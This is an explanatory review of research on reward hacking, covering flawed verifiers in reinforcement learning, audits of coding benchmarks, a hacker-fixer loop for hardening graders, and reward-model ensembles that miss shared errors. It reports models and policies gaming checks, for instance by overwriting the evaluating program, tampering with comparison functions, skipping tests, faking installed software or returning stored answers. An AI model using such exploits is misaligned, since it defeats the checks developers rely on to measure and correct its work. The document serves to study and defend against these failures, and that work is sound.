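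In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a perfect verifier for decimal addition and subtraction, then used it to train two models. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. False positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and they stopped improving.

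In two other versions, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word at the start, but when it was "python", they learned to write code-like text and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent for a perfect verifier.

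The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a verifier whose errors lay unevenly around the correct answer caused a collapse, while a verifier with more errors, spread evenly, caused only a plateau. A developer who measures a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers could therefore choose the more harmful of two verifiers.

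False negatives are a bigger problem for measuring what models can do. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in open-source Python software and pass tests it can't see. Three engineers had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks and still found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

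These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The audit is also a poor measure of false positives, because tests that accept wrong work are easier to pass, so o3 would have failed fewer of those tasks and fewer would have been audited.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. Some of the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark according to the engineers, and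 in 4.1 percent according to the agents' review. Reviewers can easily disagree about whether a test checks enough, but a wrong program that passes the test proves that it doesn't.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, had three models attack 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and they could not see the verifiers' code. They found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22 percent. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare leading models, 47 of the 89 tasks were exploitable. A language model decided which of the successful runs had cheated, and people who checked the first 49 exploitable tasks found no mistakes. (The 3,632 exploit records from this audit match the number in Terminal Wrench, so the two probably describe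 the same runs, although they count different numbers of exploitable tasks.)

Many tasks had several unrelated exploits. In one, the agent was supposed to set up a virtual display. Agents passed the tests by faking the installed software, the running process or the program that reports the display's settings. A repair that blocks one of these can leave the others open, so Zeng and colleagues repeat the search after every repair. Their procedure has seven steps:

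1. Isolate the grader. The system runs the reference solution and records which files it changes. Only these files can then pass from the agent's workspace to a separate, clean one where the verifier runs.
2. Attack. A model called the hacker reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It gets three attempts in each round.
3. Judge. A model decides whether a rewarded attempt cheated or completed the task properly.
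4. Repair. A model called the fixer studies the exploit and some legitimate solutions. It then changes the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of files that can pass between them.
5. Review the repair and replay old solutions. A model rejects any repair that weakens the checks or changes what the task requires. All the stored legitimate solutions must still pass.
6. Solve the task afresh. A model that has not seen the reference solution or the verifier attempts the task honestly, and its solution must pass.
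7. Repeat. If a repair fails step 5 or 6, the fixer learns why and tries again. If the repair passes, the hacker attacks the new version. The process ends when the hacker finds no more exploits or after 15 rounds.

The isolation in step 1 stops an agent from editing the verifier or replacing the tools it uses. But an agent can still submit a listed file that fools the verifier, or tamper with a listed file that the verifier relies on. The fixer can therefore shorten the list as well as improve the tests.

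For Terminal Bench, Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-5.6 Luna and then tested the repaired verifiers against stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. Developers will face a similar situation when they prepare verifiers for models that do not exist yet. Letting the weaker hacker read the code partly makes up for its lower ability. When the hacker couldn't read the code during the loop, Opus 5 still succeeded in 91.2 percent of attacks if it could read the final verifier, compared with 63.1 percent after the full procedure.

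The table gives results for Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts at each. All figures are percentages of attempts.

| Verifiers | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks without the verifier's code | Successful attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Isolated grader, no repairs | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| One-off repair with validation | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
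| One-off repair without validation | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |
| Loop, 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| Loop, 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| Loop, 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 67.0 |
| Loop, 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Opus 5's success rate fell from 69.9 to 12.1 percent without the code, but only from 99.3 to 63.1 percent with it. Most of the improvement without the code came from isolating the grader and from the first two rounds of repair. With the code, at least one of the three attempts still succeeded on 71.6 percent of the tasks. Many flaws therefore remained, and the repairs mainly made them harder to find.

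Which figure matters more depends on what an agent can learn about the verifier. An agent that sees only the task is like the attacker without the code. But the code for public benchmarks is often available online, and a policy in training can learn something about the verifier from the score it receives after each of many attempts. The results from Opus 5's three attempts probably underestimate what a policy could find during long training. However, Opus 5 was told to cheat, so neither figure shows how often it would cheat on its own.

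### One-off and repeated repair

For the one-off repair in the table, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated verifier and had the fixer address them all at once. The repaired verifier had to meet the same conditions as in the loop. Opus 5 then succeeded in 83.3 percent of attacks with the code, compared with 76.8 percent after only two rounds of the loop. A one-off repair without those conditions lowered the success rate to 72.5 percent but also rejected more honest work.

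Repeated repair helps because a repaired verifier contains new code, which can have its own flaws. One task was to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The hacker first replaced the tests. After the fixer blocked this, the hacker tampered with the functions that compare results. In later attacks, it made up answers for the particular cases tested, skipped tests or ended the test run early. The one-off repair also added protected tests, but left a comparison function that an attacker could change. When Opus 5 could read the code, it succeeded in all three attacks on the version from the one-off repair and none of the three on the version from the loop.

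The loop also had a larger budget. Zeng and colleagues estimate that it cost $153 in model use for 105 tasks, compared with $25 for the one-off repairs, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work. Still, it cost only about $1.45 a task, much less than paying several engineers to review each one.

The checks on repairs matter because a verifier can become impossible to exploit by rejecting everything. Without them, the loop reduced attacks with the code to 57.5 percent, but only 71.2 percent of honest attempts by Opus 5 passed. Replaying old solutions prevents some of this damage, though it can't cover every legitimate approach. In one task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a new honest solution failed because it needed a file that the fixer had removed from the list. The fixer then put the file back and kept the new checks.

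The loop also worked on two other benchmarks, though less well against attackers who could read the code. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, Opus 5's success rate fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent when it could not read the code, and from 98.9 to 74.2 percent when it could. On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, the rate fell from 93.1 percent to zero without the code, and from 98.1 to 81.1 percent with it. Isolation can't fully protect KernelBench because the verifier must run the submitted program to measure its speed. In one task, the hacker's program computed correct results during the accuracy check and then skipped the work during the speed test.

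### Checking exploits by running them

Zeng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-5.6 Sol judged the attack to be cheating. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) instead checks exploits by running them alongside a reference solution. Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked Claude Sonnet 4 for code changes that would pass the tests without fixing the problem. The model saw the problem description, the main tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution.

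A change that passes the tests may be correct, whatever the model intended, so Rajan first compared the text of each change with the reference solution. For those that differed, another model wrote a short program that ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results. Sonnet 4 had passed the tests for 14 tasks, but on three of them its supposed exploits were copies of the reference solution. That left 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4 percent. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, had counted all 14 and reported 28.6 percent.

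A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found exploits in many more of the tasks, averaging 57.8 percent over three runs. The instructions and tests were the same, so the increase came entirely from the attacker. A developer who finds few exploits with one model therefore has little assurance that a more capable model would also find few, and Rajan recommends naming the attacker when reporting such a rate.

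The 57.8 percent figure also depends on giving the attacker part of the reference solution, which a policy in training would not have. Without this excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 32.0 percent of the tasks. A solution that behaves differently from the reference is not always wrong, because a problem can have more than one good fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem description mentions lowers the rates to 21.8 percent with the excerpt and 10.2 percent without it. All these figures come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

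Running the code also revealed problems with automatic repair. Rajan asked a model to write new tests that would block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected the reference solution, so using them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Some of these tests imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the function's documented behaviour.

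A second model then judged whether the new tests blocked the exploits. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. In one run, the judge considered seven tasks repaired, but only one was. The sample was small, with only eight exploitable tasks to repair, and in some runs a file mix-up led the model to write tests for the wrong versions of the exploits. The simple remedy is to run each new test on both the reference solution and the exploit, and keep it only if the reference solution passes and the exploit fails. Zeng and colleagues' loop does part of this by replaying legitimate solutions, and its next round of attacks can reveal repairs that didn't work.

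Rajan also looked for wrong solutions in data that developers had used for training. The largest check covered records of agents' work used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had kept these records because the submitted code passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 submissions that differed from the reference solution, each from a different task, and 19.4 percent behaved differently from the reference on an input mentioned in the problem description. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One detected the random numbers used by the tests and returned stored answers.

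A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. The two models agreed that 6.4 percent of the submissions were wrong, and at least one of them judged 10.5 percent wrong. Rajan is the audit's only author, and no person labelled any of these cases. Claude models wrote the comparison programs and carried out the reviews, so they may share mistakes. The differences in behaviour are well established because anyone can rerun the code, but the judgement that a difference makes a fix wrong is less certain.

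The same method gave lower rates in two other training sets: 5.4 percent of 485 submissions in R2E-Gym and 2.3 percent of 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Seven of the nine wrong fixes in the NVIDIA sample were incomplete or broke something that had worked. Ordinary mistakes can thus earn reward from weak tests without any attempt to cheat.

Repaired benchmarks can still have flaws. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks to produce SWE-bench Pro V2, yet Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled. It also found them in 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and in 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. An agent given an hour for each task found no exploits in 61 scientific tasks. However, 5 of 40 scientific graders accepted clearly wrong results made by corrupting correct outputs, much as a fuzzer does. An attacker looks for ways to avoid the work,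 so it may never try a wrong answer that takes as much effort as a correct one.

A task can be exploitable without models usually exploiting it. Among 1,344 passing submissions from five leading models on DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9 percent) as wrong. The strict confirmation rule required three reviews by models and a difference in behaviour. The TestJack audit, which used other models and a different rule, rejected 43.5 percent of passing DeepSWE runs. The figures differ too much for either to serve as a general estimate of how often passing work is wrong.

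### Whether flawed tests harm training

In the first version of the audit, Rajan called for an experiment comparing models trained on flawed tests with models trained on repaired ones. Zhang (2026) ran such an experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. Each exercise has about three tests, which often accept wrong programs. Zhang trained one set of models with these tests as the reward and another with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise, keeping everything else the same. Before collecting results, Zhang settled on the main analysis and decided that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would be acceptable.

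On exercises not used in training, the models trained with the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper end of the estimated difference was 0.75 points, well within the limit. But the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so a developer who watched only that reward would have overestimated the models' ability.

This is good evidence against a large loss in this setting. But training with either set of tests raised scores on new exercises by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points, which the experiment can't rule out, would be a considerable part of the improvement. The main comparison also used a fairly small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 400 training steps.

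The models earned reward for many wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the weak tests but failed the generated ones, and judged the program wrong in 47.6 percent of them. In many of the others, the generated tests were at fault because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. Treating every such failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

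Zhang found no increase in the share of rewarded programs that were wrong, either in three small models or when two of them were trained again for 800 steps. One of these longer experiments was precise enough to detect a modest increase, but the other could have missed one. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training mainly rewarded existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

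How this training compares answers helps explain the result. The policy writes eight programs for each exercise, and every program that passes receives the same reward. If some of the passing programs are correct and others are wrong, the reward does not favour the wrong ones. All the reinforcement goes to wrong code only when every passing program in the group is wrong. This happened in 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one passing program.

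The experiments that found serious harm involved flaws that were easier for a policy to learn. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one word earned the reward on every problem and was much easier to produce than a correct answer. By contrast, a wrong program that passes three tests for one exercise is unlikely to help with another. For the most persistent flaw in Zhang's experiment, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the models were not repeating a single trick.

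Other cases reviewed by Gupta and Joshi fit this explanation. A policy trained against a language-model judge that overrated outputs with a stock opening phrase came to use that phrase in 94 percent of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. In an experiment where the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it, one model did so almost every time, and only 1.2 percent of its answers were correct. Each of these exploits worked on many tasks.

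A policy must also find an exploit before training can reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy able to overwrite its tests learned to do so in only two of eight runs. In the arithmetic experiments, the damage depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start and how strongly training favoured answers that contained it. When the trigger earned the reward only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

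Zhang's result may therefore not hold for larger models on longer tasks. A more capable policy might find a weakness that many tests share, such as a way to detect when a test is running. The difference between the two attackers in Rajan's audit supports this concern, though those models had instructions to look for exploits. There is also some evidence that better tests help in more realistic settings. Rajan cites the Arctic-SWE project, which strengthened the tests in three training sets for coding agents and reported gains from training on them.

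Developers can use Zhang's method to find some of the flaws with little compute. Zhang took 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the weak tests failed the generated ones. This measure predicted which exercises would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The method needs a stricter set of tests for comparison and can find only mistakes that the model already makes, whereas an attacker instructed to cheat can find exploits that the model doesn't yet produce.

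If developers can't repair everything, exploits that work across many tasks seem the most urgent to fix, because a policy can learn them from any of those tasks. Isolating the grader appears to remove many of these exploits. When Zeng and colleagues gave Opus 5 a list of publicly known exploits for such benchmarks, it succeeded in 95.4 percent of attacks on the original Terminal Bench verifiers, 18.3 percent after isolation and 5.2 percent after the full loop. They have not yet trained a model on the repaired tasks, so they haven't tested whether this protection lasts through training.

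## Reward-model ensembles: what disagreement finds and what it misses

Developers usually rely on a reward model to score summaries, advice and other work that a program can't check. They often train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an answer exploiting a flaw in one will score badly with the others. This *ensemble* removes many of the mistakes that only one member makes, but not *shared errors*, which all the members make in the same direction.

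### A large model in place of people

Testing a defence like this requires knowing how good the answers really are at every stage of optimisation, which would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the two scores diverge.

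The gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-K selection, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-K, the KL divergence is ln K − (K − 1)/K, so it grows slowly with the number of candidates. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates, it falls to 1.16. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-K formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

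Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance, whatever its size. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so policy size mattered less than one might expect. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence from the original model, although this result may depend on the training settings.

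Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on preference data. Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the score's rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

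More preference data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-K selection reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a straight-line fit to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2 percent of the variation. A fit to the logarithm explained 99.0 percent, but a fit to the number itself explained only 57.1 percent. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by less than 3 percent.

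Aouad and colleagues also derive this pattern from a theoretical model in which answer qualities are independent and normally distributed. The comparisons provide no information about answers that appear in none of them, so a policy can gain no more than it would by picking the best answer that does appear. The expected maximum of M normal variables grows roughly as √(2 ln M). They conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-K, doubling the data allows about twice as many candidates. They have tested selecting and reweighting sampled answers, but not training a policy.

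Experiments with a gold model can measure all of this because they treat that model's scores as the truth. They therefore leave out the error that arises when people's labels differ from what people want. The proxies may also resemble the gold model too closely. In the original experiments, all the reward models were versions of GPT-3, and Gao and his co-authors warn that results from their synthetic setting might not carry over to real ones because reward models' scores are substantially correlated. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident-sounding answers, optimising for confidence will raise both scores and look like progress.

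### Ways of combining scores

Suppose an ensemble has J reward models, which give an answer the scores R₁ to R_J. Researchers have mostly compared four ways of combining the models:

- The *mean* is the average of the scores.
- The *minimum* is the lowest score, so an answer does well only if every member rates it highly.
- The *variance penalty* subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer.
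- *Weight averaging*, the method known as WARM, averages the models' parameters instead of their scores. The result is a single reward model, which costs no more to run than one member.

The rule for combining reward models' scores can change which answer wins. Suppose five models score two answers to the same question. Answer A is off topic. Four of the models give it 4, but the fifth has a flaw that adds 10 points, so it gives 14. Answer B is sensible and receives 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Answer A wins if the rule is to take the mean, 6 to 5.4, but B wins if the rule is to take the lowest score, 5 to 4.

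The effect of weight averaging depends on how each network computes its scores, not just on the scores themselves. Suppose the fifth model produces its 10 extra points by multiplying two weights, each about 3.16, and both weights are zero in the other four models. After averaging, each weight is about 0.63 and their product is 0.4. The averaged model then gives A a score of 4.4, while B still gets 5.4 if nothing similar affects it.

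| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.4 | A |
| Minimum | 4 | 5 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −2 | 5.28 | B |
| Weight averaging, as in this example | 4.4 | 5.4 | B |

Taking the mean reduces the flaw's effect, but not enough, because one very large error can outweigh four accurate scores. The result of the variance penalty depends on λ. With λ at 0.01 instead of 0.5, A would win by 5.84 to 5.40. The minimum needs no such setting, but it can reject a good answer that one member underrates. For example, an answer with four scores of 9 and one of 3 would lose to B.

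If all five models have the flaw, none of the four rules prevents A from winning. Every model gives A 14, so the variance is zero, and averaging the weights leaves both of them at 3.16.

### The experiments of 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. It used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data and the initial weights of the part of the network that outputs the score.

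Human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons, so Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels in half of their experiments. They selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30 percent higher than a single reward model's with clean labels, and about 75 percent higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

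Overoptimisation was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. Both cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew to about two and a half times its initial value when the policy maximised their mean, but grew by only about 20 percent when the objective penalised variance. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean moved towards answers that some members overrated.

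These results are encouraging, but the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also asked where the differences between ensemble members should come from. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks (summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source), they fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave them 25 reward models per size.

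The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4 percent on the summarising task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A developer comparing only the accuracy figures would have missed how much the models disagreed about which answers were best. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both the summarising and the assistant tasks.

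Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. In the summarising task, Eisenstein and colleagues compared each selected summary with one from the original policy, using a larger reward model as the judge. The selected summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 percent with one whose members differed in pretraining. However, pretraining five models takes much more compute than fine-tuning five copies of one model.

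The rule for combining scores mattered less here. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum generally performed worse than the other rules. With noisy labels, by contrast, the mean was the only rule that overoptimised. Neither experiment was designed to test why, but one possible explanation is that random label errors produce many mistakes that only one member makes, which cautious rules are good at removing, while human preferences lead to more mistakes that the members share.

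Reinforcement learning still produced reward hacking in which the larger reward model's score fell as the policy's reward rose. This happened often with single models and with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it happened only with the smallest models, which had 220 million parameters. But evaluation with a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model. The larger reward model had trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, while PaLM 2 had not. A judge trained on the same data as the scorers can miss errors they share, which is a reason to treat gold scores with some caution too.

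### Exploits that fooled every member

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs had changed dramatically. They identified five exploits that using an ensemble did not prevent, even when its members had different pretraining:

- The assistant wrote far more answers as lists. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After training on the ensemble, the share was roughly 50 percent.
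- Summaries of online posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied more from the original post, and a measure of the overlap also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which removed details that could be wrong.

Similar changes appeared when the experimenters trained policies on each member separately. The two changes in the factual summaries help explain why ensembles improved results only slightly on that task. A summary can easily avoid contradicting the source by saying very little, and all the models rewarded this.

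An ensemble can miss such an exploit because its members' scores tend to differ most on close calls, and much less on answers far from the training data. Suppose people slightly preferred longer summaries but saw none longer than 50 words. Each reward model may learn that longer summaries are slightly better. The data don't show whether this holds at 100 words, so all five models may apply the same rule there and give a high score. Because they extrapolate in the same way, their agreement is no evidence that people would like the summary.

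Reward models can push policies towards a format even when the preference data shows no obvious preference for it. Preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to be lists, yet three of the five reward models, and the ensemble as a whole, led policies to write lists about half the time. A developer who checked the preference data for a bias towards lists would not have predicted this.

Later research has tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single model. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies parts of a language model into eight "experts", trains them together on preferences, and then averages their weights to form one reward model. One expert is always active and keeps a fixed share of the final average. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions trained with four or six of the other experts active at a time generally reached higher gold scores than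 WARM and than four-member ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty.

The gold score still fell after its peak, so merging the experts did not eliminate reward hacking. The reward models in this comparison were also inaccurate. On pairs of answers from a helpfulness test, the three ensembles picked the preferred answer about 55 percent of the time and Fu and Xue's best version did so 57.6 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Their gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, as was Eisenstein and colleagues' more lenient judge. The results show that a merged model can compete with an ensemble while taking less computation to run, but they are weaker evidence of how either would perform with a strong reward model.

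### Why extra members stop helping

Adding members to a failing ensemble can improve it, but the gains diminish. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement between three and four members, but usually little between four and five. The statistics of averages explain this pattern.

Suppose each of J members has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is r. The variance of the ensemble's mean error is then

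σ²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, the first part shrinks because independent mistakes tend to cancel, while the second part approaches rσ². The mean error of J independent members would have variance σ²/J, so the ensemble's mean error has the same variance as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)r) independent members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this effective size to relate correlated errors to the harm a search can do.

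Five ensemble members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent ones. Ten are equivalent to 1.82 and a hundred to 1.98, and adding more never raises the figure above 2. For a correlation of r, the limit is 1/r.

The table extends the earlier best-of-100 example to several scorers, with the same assumptions about errors. It shows the average quality of the answer with the highest mean score, which would be 2.51 with a perfect scorer.

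| Members | Effective size at r = 0.5 | Quality at r = 0.5 | Quality with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.90 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| No limit | 2 | 2.05 | 2.51 |

Two scorers with independent errors do as well as an unlimited number whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Adding one scorer that makes different mistakes can therefore help more than adding a hundred similar ones.

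Correlated errors can make an ensemble worth far fewer independent models than it contains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine language models judge about 1,000 items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. Afrin and Shihab found that ensembles of four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also cite 2025 work by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues that found correlated failures across large families of models, so using models from different developers may not be enough to avoid the problem.

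These correlations were measured on fixed sets of items or ordinary samples of answers. A policy trained against an ensemble will move towards answers that all its members score highly, so the correlation may be higher on the answers it ends up producing. The exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found are some evidence of this.

Afrin and Shihab also prove an upper limit on the average quality lost by choosing the candidate the ensemble scores highest, out of K, instead of the best one. If the errors have light tails, this loss is at most 2√(2v ln K), where v measures the spread of the ensemble's mean error. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance given above. When r is 0.5, going from five members to an unlimited number lowers the limit by only about 9 percent. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by 41 percent. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit, but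 a developer can't rely on extra members to make up for a much wider search. The guarantee also doesn't automatically hold during training, when each new answer depends on how earlier ones scored.

One experiment tested real reward models on school maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and ensembles of up to five reward models chose among them. Picking the answer with the highest mean score across all five models gave a correct answer on 10 percent of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5 percent for the best single model. The minimum, the variance penalty and a rule that weighted members by their measured errors each reached 10.8 percent. These differences are too small to show that any rule beats the plain mean.

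For about 37 percent of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct, so the ensembles missed most of the correct answers available to them. Averaged over all possible ensembles, five-member ensembles chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8 points, and overstated the chosen answer's quality by clearly less. However, the model writing the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems on an average attempt, and results might differ with a better model.

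### Using disagreement to choose what to label

Even if an ensemble's score can't be trusted, a developer might be able to use disagreement among its members to decide where to ask people for more labels. ReQueST, the method for asking people about hypothetical behaviour, uses disagreement this way in one of its four searches. The early evidence for this approach in language models was disappointing.

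In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving tried two ways of using an ensemble to choose pairs of summaries for people to compare. One picked the pairs on which the members' predictions varied most. The other chose a member at random and took the example it rated highest. Neither produced a significantly better reward model than labelling random pairs. In tests on artificial data with a known level of label noise, the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its actual error, even in the best case, which probably explains why it was a poor guide for choosing pairs.

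Gleave and Irving suspected that sharing a pretrained model made their ensemble members too similar. The later results on pretraining seeds make this plausible, though those experiments did not test the choice of labels. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab used disagreement to choose preference data for training a policy, but they had only three training runs to compare and could not tell whether it helped.

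Correlated errors give another reason to expect weak results. Suppose an ensemble has J members whose errors have equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation r, and no member consistently scores higher than another. Their disagreement, measured as the average variance among their scores, is then σ²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, disagreement is 0.4σ² and the variance of the mean error is 0.6σ². At a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08σ² while the variance of the mean error rises to 0.92σ², so the ensemble looks more certain even though its average score is less reliable. Using disagreement to choose what to label will therefore mostly correct mistakes that averaging already reduces. An attacker guided by disagreement will also tend to miss the errors that members share.

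### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that neither the variance nor any other statistic calculated from the ensemble members' scores can identify a shared error without outside information or further assumptions.

Each member's score for an answer can be written as the answer's quality q plus that member's error e, plus a constant for the question that doesn't affect the choice between answers. Suppose h is any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. If we add h to each answer's quality and subtract it from every member's error, the scores don't change, since (q + h) + (e − h) = q + e. Someone who sees only the scores therefore can't tell whether an answer's quality is q or q + h.

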